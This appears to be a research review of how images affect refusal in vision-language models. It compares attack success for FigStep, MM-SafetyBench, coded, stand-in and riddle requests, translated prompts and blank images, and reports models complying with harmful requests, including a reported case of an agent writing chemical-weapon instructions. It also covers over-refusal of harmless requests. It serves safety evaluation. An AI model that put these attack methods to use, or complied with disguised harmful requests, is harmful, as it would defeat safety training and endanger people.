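Those models are now old. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reran several older attacks on six newer models, using requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The attacks included FigStep and some from MM-SafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark that pairs typed questions with images that contain words, a picture from an image generator, or both. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate in percent with one try, then with the best of five.

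| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench, words | MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | MM-SafetyBench, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0 / 45.9 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 6.3 / 6.3 | 11.5 / 11.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 / 10.1 | 11.9 / 11.9 | 22.2 / 22.2 | 20.3 / 20.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 / 10.1 | 4.4 / 5.0 | 7.6 / 7.6 | 6.8 / 6.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 / 3.8 | 3.8 / 5.7 | 6.3 / 10.8 | 3.4 / 6.1 |
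| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0 / 49.1 | 24.5 / 33.3 | 32.9 / 48.7 | 29.1 / 44.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3 / 11.3 | 32.7 / 37.7 | 41.1 / 56.3 | 45.3 / 60.8 |

GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of these attacks, while Qwen3-VL-235B answered about half of the FigStep requests within five tries, more than two years after the attack became public. How vulnerable a model is to pictured text also depends on the attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.9 percent of the FigStep requests but only 5.0 percent of the MM-SafetyBench requests that used pictured words. Of the two Qwen models, the larger was much weaker against FigStep, while the smaller was somewhat weaker against MM-SafetyBench.

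Generated pictures were also more effective attacks than images of text on all six models when counting the best of five tries, though the difference was sometimes small. The weakness MM-SafetyBench exploits is therefore not limited to text in images.

Newer models don't always do better, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered none of the FigStep requests in the tests that Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran in 2025. Haiku 4.5 is from a later generation, but it is a smaller model and was tested with different requests and judges, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's models got worse. Still, a model's release date is a poor guide to how it will handle a particular attack.

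If every FigStep request had the same 33 percent chance of working on Claude Haiku 4.5, and each try were independent, about 86 percent would have worked within five tries, but only 45.9 percent did. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the same calculation gives about 90 percent, against an actual 49.1 percent. Success therefore depended heavily on the request, with some requests working readily and others hardly ever. Something about the content of the picture made a difference, though it might have been how well the model understood the request rather than how harmful the request seemed.

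### When an attack fails

Azulay and colleagues had three language models sort each answer into refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance, and counted only full compliance as a successful attack. The resulting attack success rate does not distinguish among the other three outcomes. A model that misread the picture and described something irrelevant would score as well as one that understood the request and declined it.

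The judges agreed unanimously on 84.3 percent of 3,975 runs, and most of their disagreements were over whether the model had misunderstood. Of the disagreements, 35.4 percent were between misunderstanding and compliance, 31.1 percent were between misunderstanding and refusal, and only 3.8 percent were between refusal and compliance. Azulay and colleagues warn that many attacks may be failing because the models can't yet interpret the images, in which case better vision would make the attacks more effective.

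One of their own attacks, for example, hides harmful concepts in riddles. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for 39.6 percent of the typed riddles but only 13.8 percent of the pictured ones, and four other models also fell for fewer of the pictured versions. The researchers attributed the difference to ambiguity rather than greater safety, because the models misunderstood the pictured riddles more often. The same problem came up in *MULTITRUST* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a test of 21 models that included text attacks turned into screenshots. Its researchers added a simplified attack of their own to reduce the models' confusion.

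A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, because the model must have understood enough of the request to give a harmful answer. But FigStep on Claude Haiku 4.5 changes the channel, the wording and the task together, and without the same task in typed form, there is no baseline for isolating the effect of the image.

### Developers' own tests of image inputs

Before release, developers also test how their models respond to images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports the percentage of responses without disallowed content when harmful requests combine typed text with an image. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.6% for hate, 95.0% for extremism, 92.3% for self-harm and 98.6% for erotic content. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 90.9% and 99.4%. OpenAI ran its content tests without the product's additional safeguards, so these scores reflect the models'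 own behaviour.

Sol scored similarly on a separate set of challenging conversations, with 98.2 for hate, 90.6 for extremism and 93.4 for self-harm. The requests were different, so comparing the scores doesn't measure the gap between typed text and text in images. The image test also has no category for instructions on how to commit crimes, which are central to the attack studies. A response passes if it contains no disallowed content, so a model can pass by misreading the image and giving a harmless answer.

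In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the image tests, though its score for hate fell by a statistically insignificant amount. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did about as well as their predecessors overall and better on erotic content. Strong results on these tests don't guarantee that a model will resist someone looking for a weakness. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that every model it covered did substantially worse under adversarial testing than on standard benchmarks, both with text alone and with images.

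Anthropic has described a related problem in models that operate a computer through its graphical interface. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, the company's pilot tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in these settings. A model working this way typically sees the screen as an image, but it is also carrying out a task, such as filling in a spreadsheet. The Decoder attributes the weakness to the task, suggesting that models learn to refuse in conversation but do not fully carry this over to using tools.

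## Matched comparisons of typed and pictured requests

Attacks usually change more than whether the request is typed or pictured. In a matched comparison, researchers give the same model the same request twice, once as text and once in an image, and keep the accompanying instruction, the number of tries and the method of judging the same. If the model then refuses one version more often than the other, the most likely cause is the switch between text and image.

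*MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) compares requests that include photographs with typed versions of the same requests. It contains 400 prompts that are dangerous only when the text and photograph are combined. For example, a user says they plan to eat "this" and attaches a photograph of dishwasher tablets. The typed version of each prompt names the object instead. MiniCPM-2.6, an open model from 2024, gave unsafe answers to 7.3 percent of the prompts with photographs and 2.5 percent of the typed ones. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0 percent of both.

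They also counted answers that were harmless only because the model had misinterpreted the prompt, which they call "safe by accident". GPT-4o gave such answers to 5.5 percent of the prompts with photographs and 0.5 percent of the typed ones. For MiniCPM-2.6, the figures were 9.0 and 2.3 percent, so its unsafe rate with photographs might have been even higher if it had interpreted those prompts more accurately.

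The same words can be easy or hard to read depending on how they are pictured, so a gap in scores might come from the material and not from the model. *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes *PM4Bench*, a test of models in many languages that controls for this by using parallel texts and the same templates, backgrounds and font families throughout.

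### Ten open models and 472 requests

Li and colleagues came close to a matched comparison for pictured text. They tested ten open models on 472 harmful requests under eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an everyday photograph, a harmful picture, and the words of the request in plain type, in imitation handwriting or in a poster design. They combined each condition with three typed queries: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral query asking the model to list the steps of the activity in the image. This gave 24 combinations and about 11,300 trials per model. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

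The closest match is between the request typed on its own and the same request shown in plain type in an image, accompanied by the neutral query. The table gives refusal rates in percent. In the last column, a harmful picture replaced the words and the neutral query stayed the same.

| Model | Typed request | Pictured request | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
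| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

The ten models refused an average of 92.6 percent of the typed requests and 87.5 percent of the pictured ones. For seven of the models, the two rates were within 5 percentage points of each other, and one of these, Gemma, refused the pictured requests more often. The other three refused pictured requests 12 to 18 points less often than typed ones.

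The numbers in the models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In the Qwen3-VL family, the gap shrank from 13.3 points at 2 billion parameters to 1.9 at 8 billion and 0.2 at 32 billion. This fits the recoding explanation if larger models form a clearer meaning from pictured words. But the larger InternVL model had a slightly bigger gap than the smaller one, so size may not be the reason. It also doesn't seem to matter much whether developers add vision early or late. Li and colleagues class both Gemma and GLM as natively multimodal, yet the two are at opposite ends of the table.

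All ten models refused words shown in an image more often than harmful pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read from the image. But a picture may convey what the user wants less clearly than a sentence, so some of the answers to harmful pictures may have been reasonable.

### Other differences between the two conditions

The typed requests simply asked for something, whereas the pictured requests came with a neutral query that told the model to list steps. Tests of *FigStep* showed that an instruction to complete something can greatly increase an attack's success, so this difference could account for some of GLM's 17.5-point drop. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the image, researchers would need to type out the harmful text and add the neutral query to it.

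The mere presence of an image may also matter. When Li and colleagues attached a blank image to the typed request, GLM's refusal rate fell from 79.2 to 71.8 percent. Researchers disagree about whether images generally make models more or less likely to refuse, a question Zhang and colleagues studied using blank images.

Li and colleagues also chose requests that models tend to refuse. They started with 992 suitable requests and removed the 520 that fewer than eight of the ten models refused when typed. This rule guarantees an average typed refusal rate of at least 80 percent but sets no minimum for pictured requests. It therefore makes a gap more likely to appear, which makes the results from models that showed almost no gap more convincing. But the remaining requests are plainly harmful. The gap could be larger for borderline requests, where a slightly weaker signal from pictured words might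 be enough to change the decision.

The judge had to label each response as either refusal or compliance, and its instructions counted a generic answer that avoided the request as a refusal. If a model misread the picture and gave bland advice, the judge might have recorded a refusal. The images showed plain black type on white, which is easy to read, so this probably matters more for the weaker models than for those that refused nearly everything. The gaps at the bottom of the table could therefore be too small.

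### Harmful words beside a harmless question

In the trials with an unrelated harmless question, the user is not asking about the picture, so a refusal must come from the image or from general overcaution. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 1.1 percent of these questions without an image, 8.8 percent with an everyday photograph, and 54.5 percent with a harmful request pictured in plain type, so the pictured words evidently triggered refusals.

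Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, refused harmless questions about as often when the image contained harmful words (10.6 percent) as when it was an everyday photograph (10.8 percent). Yet it refused every pictured request when the neutral query directed it to the image. It seems to have read the words in both cases but refused because of them only when the user was asking for what they described.

The appearance of the words also mattered. All ten models refused fewer harmless questions when the harmful words were on a poster than when they were in plain type. Gemma's refusal rate fell from 32.1 percent with plain type to 21.6 percent with handwriting and 13.6 percent with a poster. The recoding explanation predicts this kind of graded effect. But a poster also looks less like an instruction from the user, so Gemma may have read the words equally well and treated them as less relevant.

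Li and colleagues also tested typed harmful requests with a picture of the same words attached. InternVL3.5-8B refused 92.3 percent of the requests without an image, 91.2 percent with a blank image and 81.8 percent with the pictured copy. This drop should not have occurred if only typed tokens mattered, and refusals should have risen if pictured words simply added to the evidence of harm. Most of the other models showed a much smaller drop or none.

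### Commercial models

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) found little difference between typed and image prompts in some commercial models. Professional red teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, wrote 726 prompts, half typed and half with images, and gave each image prompt a typed equivalent. People then rated the answers for harm. GPT-5 produced harmful content for 27.4 percent of the image prompts and 26.2 percent of the typed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for about 19 and 20 percent, respectively. Mistral's Pixtral Large produced harmful content more often for typed prompts (60 percent) than for image prompts (50 percent).

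Only some of the images contained harmful text. Others showed something harmful next to innocuous text, or something harmless next to a harmful typed request, so these figures can't isolate the effect of harmful text in images. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which covers the project's first phase and an older set of models, separates the three kinds. It estimates a 15.7 percent chance of a harmful answer when the harmful text was in the image, and 22.2 percent when it was typed next to a harmless image. The margins of error overlap, so typed text was not clearly worse, but the estimates give no sign that pictured text was more dangerous.

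### Codes, stand-ins and riddles

Azulay and colleagues also tested hidden requests in both typed and pictured form. In coded requests, other symbols replace the words, and the model gets a key. In stand-in requests, a harmless word or object replaces a harmful one, and the context reveals the real meaning. In riddle requests, the model has to work out the missing concepts. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded within five tries.

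| Model | Code, typed | Code, pictured | Stand-in, typed | Stand-in object, pictured | Stand-in word, pictured | Riddle, typed | Riddle, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 48.6 | – | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.4 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
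| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 38.4 |

Azulay and colleagues report that the pictured code succeeded almost four times as often as the typed one on Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of the difference came from cybercrime, where the success rate rose from 6.1 to 72.7 percent. For misinformation, the rate was 33.3 percent in both versions. No other model showed a gap of more than about 8 percentage points for the code.

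They conclude that safety training on text does not automatically generalise to the same harmful intent in visual form. Taken literally, this claim is modest, and one clear exception is enough to support it. But they also describe the failure as systematic, which the table as a whole does not support. It contains 23 comparisons between pictured and typed versions, counting the typed stand-in once for each of its pictured counterparts. The pictured version succeeded more often in 11 and the typed version in 12, and the average difference is less than half a percentage point. Results differed even between related models, with pictured stand-ins much more effective than typed ones on Gemini 3.1 Pro but less effective on Gemini 3 Flash.

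Azulay and colleagues also report that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 95.2 percent of the time when the code was typed and misunderstood it 0.6 percent of the time. When the code was pictured, the model refused 45.8 percent of the time and misunderstood it 37.2 percent of the time. Excluding the misunderstandings, it refused about 96 percent of the typed codes and 73 percent of the pictured ones, so misunderstanding explains only part of the drop in refusals.

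The same calculation gives a different result for riddles. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood 67.8 percent of the pictured riddles and 37.1 percent of the typed ones. Of the rest, it refused about 80 percent of the pictured riddles and 60 percent of the typed ones. Qwen3-VL-235B refused 42 percent of the remaining pictured riddles and 44 percent of the remaining typed ones. This correction is rough, because a model can refuse a suspicious riddle without solving it. Even so, the riddle results provide no evidence that pictures weaken refusal once a model understands them.

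The typed and pictured versions also differ in ways besides their channel. The typed code uses made-up words, while the pictured code uses shapes or small pictures, which may be harder to decode. The typed stand-ins appear in sentences and the pictured ones appear in scenes or on objects such as book covers, so the surrounding clues differ. Two of the pictured attacks, the stand-in objects and the riddles, don't depend on pictured text, so they provide evidence about hidden meaning in images but little evidence about requests written plainly in a picture.

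### Signs of refusal inside Qwen3-VL

Azulay and colleagues also examined the internal states of two Qwen models. In Qwen3-VL-32B, they took the average difference between the states for harmful and harmless requests as a "refusal direction". They then measured how closely the states for other inputs aligned with this direction at each layer. In the late layers, the alignment was strongest for harmful typed requests, moderate for harmful pictures, and much weaker for stand-ins.

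The moderate signal for pictures fits the recoding explanation, but these pictures showed harmful objects rather than written requests. Replacing the harmful word with a typed stand-in also weakened the signal, so hiding the word had a similar effect in text and in images.

Azulay and colleagues studied the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B with the logit lens, a method that converts a layer's internal state into the words the model would favour if it answered from that layer. They compared 20 images of dangerous objects with edited copies in which a harmless object replaced the dangerous one. Words for danger still scored highly in the middle and later layers for the edited copies, presumably because the rest of the scene suggested them. They suggest that the model may work out the dangerous meaning only after the point where it would decide to refuse.

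The evidence for this is preliminary because the experiment only asked the model to describe an object in one word, so it had no harmful request to refuse. To support the timing account for pictured text, researchers would need to show that a request's meaning forms later when the request is pictured than when it is typed, and that this delay predicts which requests the model answers.

### Picturing only the harmful phrases

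In *Text2VLM*, Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025) moved only part of each request into an image. Their program finds the phrases that make a typed prompt harmful, lists them in a picture, and leaves numbered gaps in the typed text. They applied it to four sets of harmful prompts, two on cyberattacks and one each on hate speech and medical harm. They tested two versions of LLaVA 1.6 and two of VILA 1.5, all open models.

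The models refused fewer requests when the phrases were in a picture. The drop was clearest for the medical prompts, which the models had usually refused when typed. Refusals could not fall much for some other sets, including the hate speech prompts and one of the cyberattack sets, because the models had refused so few of those requests when typed. The models understood nearly all of a set of harmless control prompts when typed, but noticeably fewer when the key words were pictured.

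The measure of understanding is hard to interpret for the harmful prompts because it counts any refusal as understanding. A model that refused a typed prompt and then gave a confused answer to the pictured one would score lower on both refusal and understanding. The program also shortened prompts of more than 200 characters, so some pairs differed in wording. People checked 80 examples and found that the program had left some harmful content in the typed text of 20.

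Filling in gaps from a numbered list is a separate task that could reduce refusals even without a picture. A typed list would have tested this. The four models are also old and poor at reading text in images, as Downer and colleagues acknowledge. Their results show that splitting a request between text and an image could weaken refusal in that generation of models, but not how much of the effect came from the picture.

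### Language as another change of form

Translating a request, like showing it in an image, changes its tokens but keeps its meaning almost the same. If refusal depended only on whether the text was typed, a model should refuse a request typed in Finnish just as it would refuse the same request in English. The same would be true if refusal depended only on meaning, as long as the model understood Finnish.

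In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on 100,440 image-text pairs in ten languages. In about half the pairs, the typed text contains the harmful request and the image is harmless. In the rest, most of the harm is in the image, as a scene, a few written words, or both. When the harm was in the typed text, attacks succeeded 44.1 percent of the time in English and Chinese and 47.9 percent in the other eight languages. When it was mostly in the image, they succeeded 34.4 percent of the time in English and Chinese and 31.7 percent in the other languages.

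Shi and colleagues think models are weaker against typed harm in languages other than English and Chinese because they had less safety training in these languages. They also think that poorer understanding of the images gives some accidental protection. Their results for Qwen's models are consistent with this. For typed harm, the gap between these languages and English and Chinese grew from 2.5 points in Qwen2-VL to 11.9 in Qwen3-VL, because the newer models improved much more in English and Chinese. When the harm was in the image, attacks on Qwen3-VL also succeeded more often in these languages than in English and Chinese.

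Overall, attacks succeeded 47.2 percent of the time when the harm was typed and 32.3 percent when it was in the image. The two halves contain different requests, so this gap does not mean that typed requests are more dangerous. The typed half spells out the harmful request in full, while an image with written words usually holds only a short phrase and appears next to a mild typed question.

Within the image half, attacks succeeded 21.2 percent of the time when the image showed a scene, 35.5 percent when it showed written words and 40.1 percent when it showed both. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models refuse pictured words more often than harmful pictures. Both results can be true if words make the request clearer. A model that understands the request better has more reason to refuse it, but can also answer it more fully if it complies. A vague scene may produce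 an answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful.

Shi and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that kept the typed text fixed. On three models, harmful text in English and Chinese succeeded 19.1 percent of the time on its own, 34.4 percent with an image of random noise and 43.8 percent with a related picture. Some of the increase could be because they had worded the text to refer to an image, so a model that received no image may have had nothing specific to answer.

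In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) matched the two channels more closely by translating harmful prompts into seven languages and sending each one both as plain text and as an image of that text. They found that the images lowered refusal rates and raised attack success, most of all in languages with less training data, such as Slovenian, Czech and Valencian. The effects of changing the language and showing the text as an image therefore seem to compound each other. This is easier to explain if each change weakens the link between the words and their harmful meaning than if refusal switches off outside typed text.

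The language of a prompt can also affect safety for reasons unrelated to how well the model understands it. Röttger and colleagues found that MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.0 percent of their photograph prompts in English and 36.5 percent in Hindi. The model began its answers with "yes" much more often in Hindi than in the other languages. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to these prompts in any language they tested.

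### What remains of the channel explanation

Models refused most pictured requests, which contradicts the strong form of the channel explanation, that only typed tokens trigger refusal. Gemma, Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3-VL models refused more than 95 percent of them, and even GLM, the least cautious model in Li and colleagues' test, refused 61.7 percent. GLM refused only 10.4 percent of the time when the same neutral query came with a harmful picture instead of a pictured request, so the pictured words must have caused most of its refusals.

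A weaker form of the explanation is still possible. Developers may have directly trained some of these models to refuse pictured requests. Such a model could have learned separate cues for typed and pictured words without connecting either to a common meaning. It would then refuse both kinds of request equally often, so refusal rates could not distinguish it from a model that responds to meaning.

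Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to coded requests create a problem for the channel explanation, even though they seem at first to be its best support. In both the typed and pictured versions, the instructions were to write out the decoded request before carrying it out, so the harmful words were already in the model's context as text tokens when it began to comply. If those tokens were enough to trigger refusal, Claude should have refused the pictured version about as often as the typed one. Either Claude treats words it has written differently from words a user has typed, or it was already going to comply by the time it wrote them.

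## Experiments with blank images

A typographic attack adds an image and puts words in it, and either change could affect refusals. To study the effect of adding an image on its own, Zhang and colleagues typed requests as usual and attached a plain white picture. None of the requests mentioned an image. Since the picture contained no words, any change in refusals can't be due to words in the image.

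The researchers tested 17 open models from nine families. Five of the models have an optional reasoning mode and were tested with it on and off, which gave 22 settings. The researchers tested each setting on 1,319 harmless requests and 655 harmful ones from OR-Bench, a dataset for studying over-refusal. The harmless requests sound risky; one, for example, is about creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each answer was a refusal.

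Testing both harmful and safe requests matters because earlier results seemed to conflict. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91 percent of a set of malicious requests sent as text alone and 56.87 percent when a blank image was added. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a version of Qwen2-VL-7B with extra safety training refused more often when given an image, rejecting 17.62 percent of a set of safe instructions without an image and 42.15 percent with a white one. Because each comparison used only one kind of request, neither could show whether the image made the model worse at telling harmful requests from safe ones or only changed how often it refused.

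### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, distinguishes these two possibilities. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Then:

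- separation: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

If all requests are arranged along a scale of apparent harm, with the harmless ones forming one bell curve and the harmful ones another of the same width, the separation d' is the distance between the two peaks. The threshold c is the point above which the model refuses, measured from halfway between the peaks. A lower c means the model refuses more.

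When the requests were typed, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1 percent of the harmful ones and 40.0 percent of the harmless ones. The corresponding z values are 1.29 and −0.25, so c is −(1.29 − 0.25) / 2, or about −0.52. With a blank picture, it refused 96.8 percent of the harmful requests and 74.1 percent of the harmless ones, which raises the z values to 1.85 and 0.65 and lowers c to about −1.25. The model became much stricter, refusing roughly 450 more harmless requests and 44 more harmful ones. It also became somewhat worse at telling the two kinds apart, with its separation falling from about 1.5 to 1.2.

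The Clean version of LLaVA-1.5 changed in the opposite direction. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) made this version in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* by retraining the model without examples that a classifier had flagged as harmful. When Zhang and colleagues attached the blank picture, its refusals fell from 61.8 to 29.3 percent of harmful requests and from 20.9 to 4.8 percent of harmless ones. Its separation stayed at about 1.1, meaning it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before. Its threshold rose from 0.25 to 1.10, meaning it refused far fewer requests of both kinds.

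### Ten settings stricter and seven looser

The blank picture made 10 of the 22 settings stricter and 7 looser, and had no clear effect on the other 5. The table gives refusal rates in percent for some of the other settings. The last column gives the change in threshold with its sign reversed, so a positive number means a stricter model.

| Setting | Harmless, typed → with blank image | Harmful, typed → with blank image | Shift |
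|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8 → 23.0 | 71.0 → 89.2 | +0.76 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 → 15.6 | 76.9 → 92.5 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 81.4 → 71.1 | 98.6 → 98.9 | −0.12 (unclear) |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6 → 4.2 | 48.2 → 23.8 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8 → 27.8 | 97.5 → 93.4 | −0.54 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 22.9 → 3.0 | 90.7 → 71.0 | −0.95 |

In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly for both harmful and safe requests, refusals of both kinds rose or fell together, as the threshold explanation predicts. That explanation also reconciles the earlier results, since a blank image can make one model answer more harmful requests and another refuse more safe ones.

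Besides the refusal threshold, the blank image also changed how well the models separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Separation fell clearly in eight settings and rose in three. With the image, Pixtral refused half as many harmful requests but about the same number of harmless ones, so it mostly became worse at telling them apart, although its calculated threshold also loosened.

The blank picture moved c up or down by an average of 0.42, which is fairly large. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same formulas to typed requests in 13 models. Replacing system prompts that emphasised direct answers with ones that emphasised refusal lowered c by an average of 0.25, from 0.55 to 0.30. The two studies used different models and requests, but a blank picture seems to affect refusals at least as much as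 a substantial change in a model's instructions.

### Photographs and filler text

An everyday photograph usually had about the same effect as the blank picture. Across the 22 settings, the shifts they produced had a correlation of 0.97. Smaller pictures, larger pictures and sets of four never reversed the direction of a clear shift, and in most settings a small picture had nearly the full effect.

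The content of the picture mattered in a few cases. With reasoning off, MiMo-VL refused 93.9 percent of harmful requests typed without a picture, 69.6 percent with the blank picture and 87.5 percent with a photograph. The refusal rate of GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off hardly changed with a blank picture but clearly fell when the researchers used 20 different photographs.

An image also makes the input longer, so the researchers added neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. In 11 of the 15 settings with a clear shift, the filler had much less effect than the image or moved the threshold the other way. In the other four, including Gemma-3-12B, it moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or further. The extra length might explain the result in those four settings, but not in most of the others.

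### Where the image acts

A picture that comes after the request can't affect the internal states at the request's own tokens, because each position in a prompt draws only on earlier ones. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, so the picture must have affected refusal later, at the end of the prompt or during the answer.

Zhang and colleagues then left the picture in place but prevented all later positions from attending to it. In this test, MiMo-VL with reasoning off refused 93.9 percent of harmful requests when typed, 67.9 percent with the picture and 96.0 percent with attention blocked. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 46 of 100 harmless requests when typed, 82 with the picture and 55 with attention blocked. Both LLaVA versions also moved back towards their typed rates, but the result for Kimi-VL was not statistically clear. Blocking did not always restore the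 typed rate exactly, perhaps because the picture's tokens still changed the positions of the tokens after them.

The researchers also produced part of the effect without a picture, using a method from *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026). They measured the average change that the blank picture made to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Adding this change to the model's internal state for typed harmless requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, and subtracting it for requests with the picture lowered them from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size had no clear effect. This test covered one model and only harmless requests.

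Yin and colleagues had used the method on models that were less likely to refuse when given an image. They found that harmless images and attack images moved the internal states in nearly the same direction. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the average change caused by harmless images raised the refusal rate for attacks from 15.9 to 61.9 percent. They counted refusals by searching the start of each answer for standard refusal phrases. When they used a language model to judge the answers instead, the average gain across the models and layers they tested fell from 41 to 8 percentage points. Much of the change may therefore have been in how the models worded their answers.

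### The dispute over the typed query

Li and colleagues concluded that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, but the two studies tested five of the same models, and their results for harmful requests are similar. The table gives refusal rates in percent, first for the typed request alone and then with a blank image. Reasoning was off for models that have the option.

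| Model | Li and colleagues, harmful | Zhang and colleagues, harmful | Zhang and colleagues, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6 | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 → 98.5 | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0 | 97.1 → 97.9 | 40.6 → 42.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 87.4 → 83.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 → 91.2 | 95.4 → 89.6 | 31.5 → 27.8 |

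The disagreement comes largely from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues used harmful requests that most models refuse when typed, and ordinary harmless questions that models nearly always answer. A change in a model's threshold for refusing has little effect on refusal rates that are already near 0 or 100 percent. For example, making a model stricter by 0.5 raises a refusal rate of 50 percent to 69 percent, but a rate of 98 percent only to 99.5 percent. The blank picture raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests by about 1.5 points in both studies, but its refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose by 27 points.

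Even the data from Zhang and colleagues support the word "primarily". In all 22 settings, the gap between the refusal rates for typed harmful and typed harmless requests was larger than the change that the blank picture made to either rate. What a request asks for therefore matters more than whether a picture comes with it. The words "not the image" are too strong if they mean that the image makes little difference, because it can determine whether a model refuses many borderline requests. Li and colleagues did limit their conclusion to requests that most models refuse, and they noted that Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter with any image.

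Neither study tested hosted commercial models, and there is little evidence on whether blank images affect other models. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of added safety defences, found that a blank image made no difference to its target models when they had no such defence. In *MMJailBench* (2026), a test that varies the parts of an attack separately, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded relatively often without an image. The model may be stricter when it receives an image, but we can't tell without matching harmless requests.

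### What a change in threshold can explain

In a less strict model, a typographic attack may succeed partly because the prompt includes an image, whatever the image shows. Adding a blank image cut refusals of harmful requests by about half in Pixtral and Clean LLaVA-1.5. Tests of an attack on either model should therefore compare it with a blank image as well as with typed text, to isolate the effect of the words in the image. The evidence is limited, however, because the researchers counted refusals and did not check whether the other answers contained anything harmful.

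The threshold explanation covers only part of the gap in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. In tests by Li and colleagues, a blank image could account for about 7 points of the model's 17.5-point drop. The rest would then come from the words shown in the image or the different typed instruction.

The explanation predicts the wrong result for Qwen3-VL-2B. A blank image made the model stricter in both studies, yet it refused pictured requests less often than typed ones. Something about the pictured words or the accompanying instruction must have outweighed the extra strictness. A general effect of images also cannot explain why the same picture produced such different results with different typed instructions in the tests of *FigStep*.

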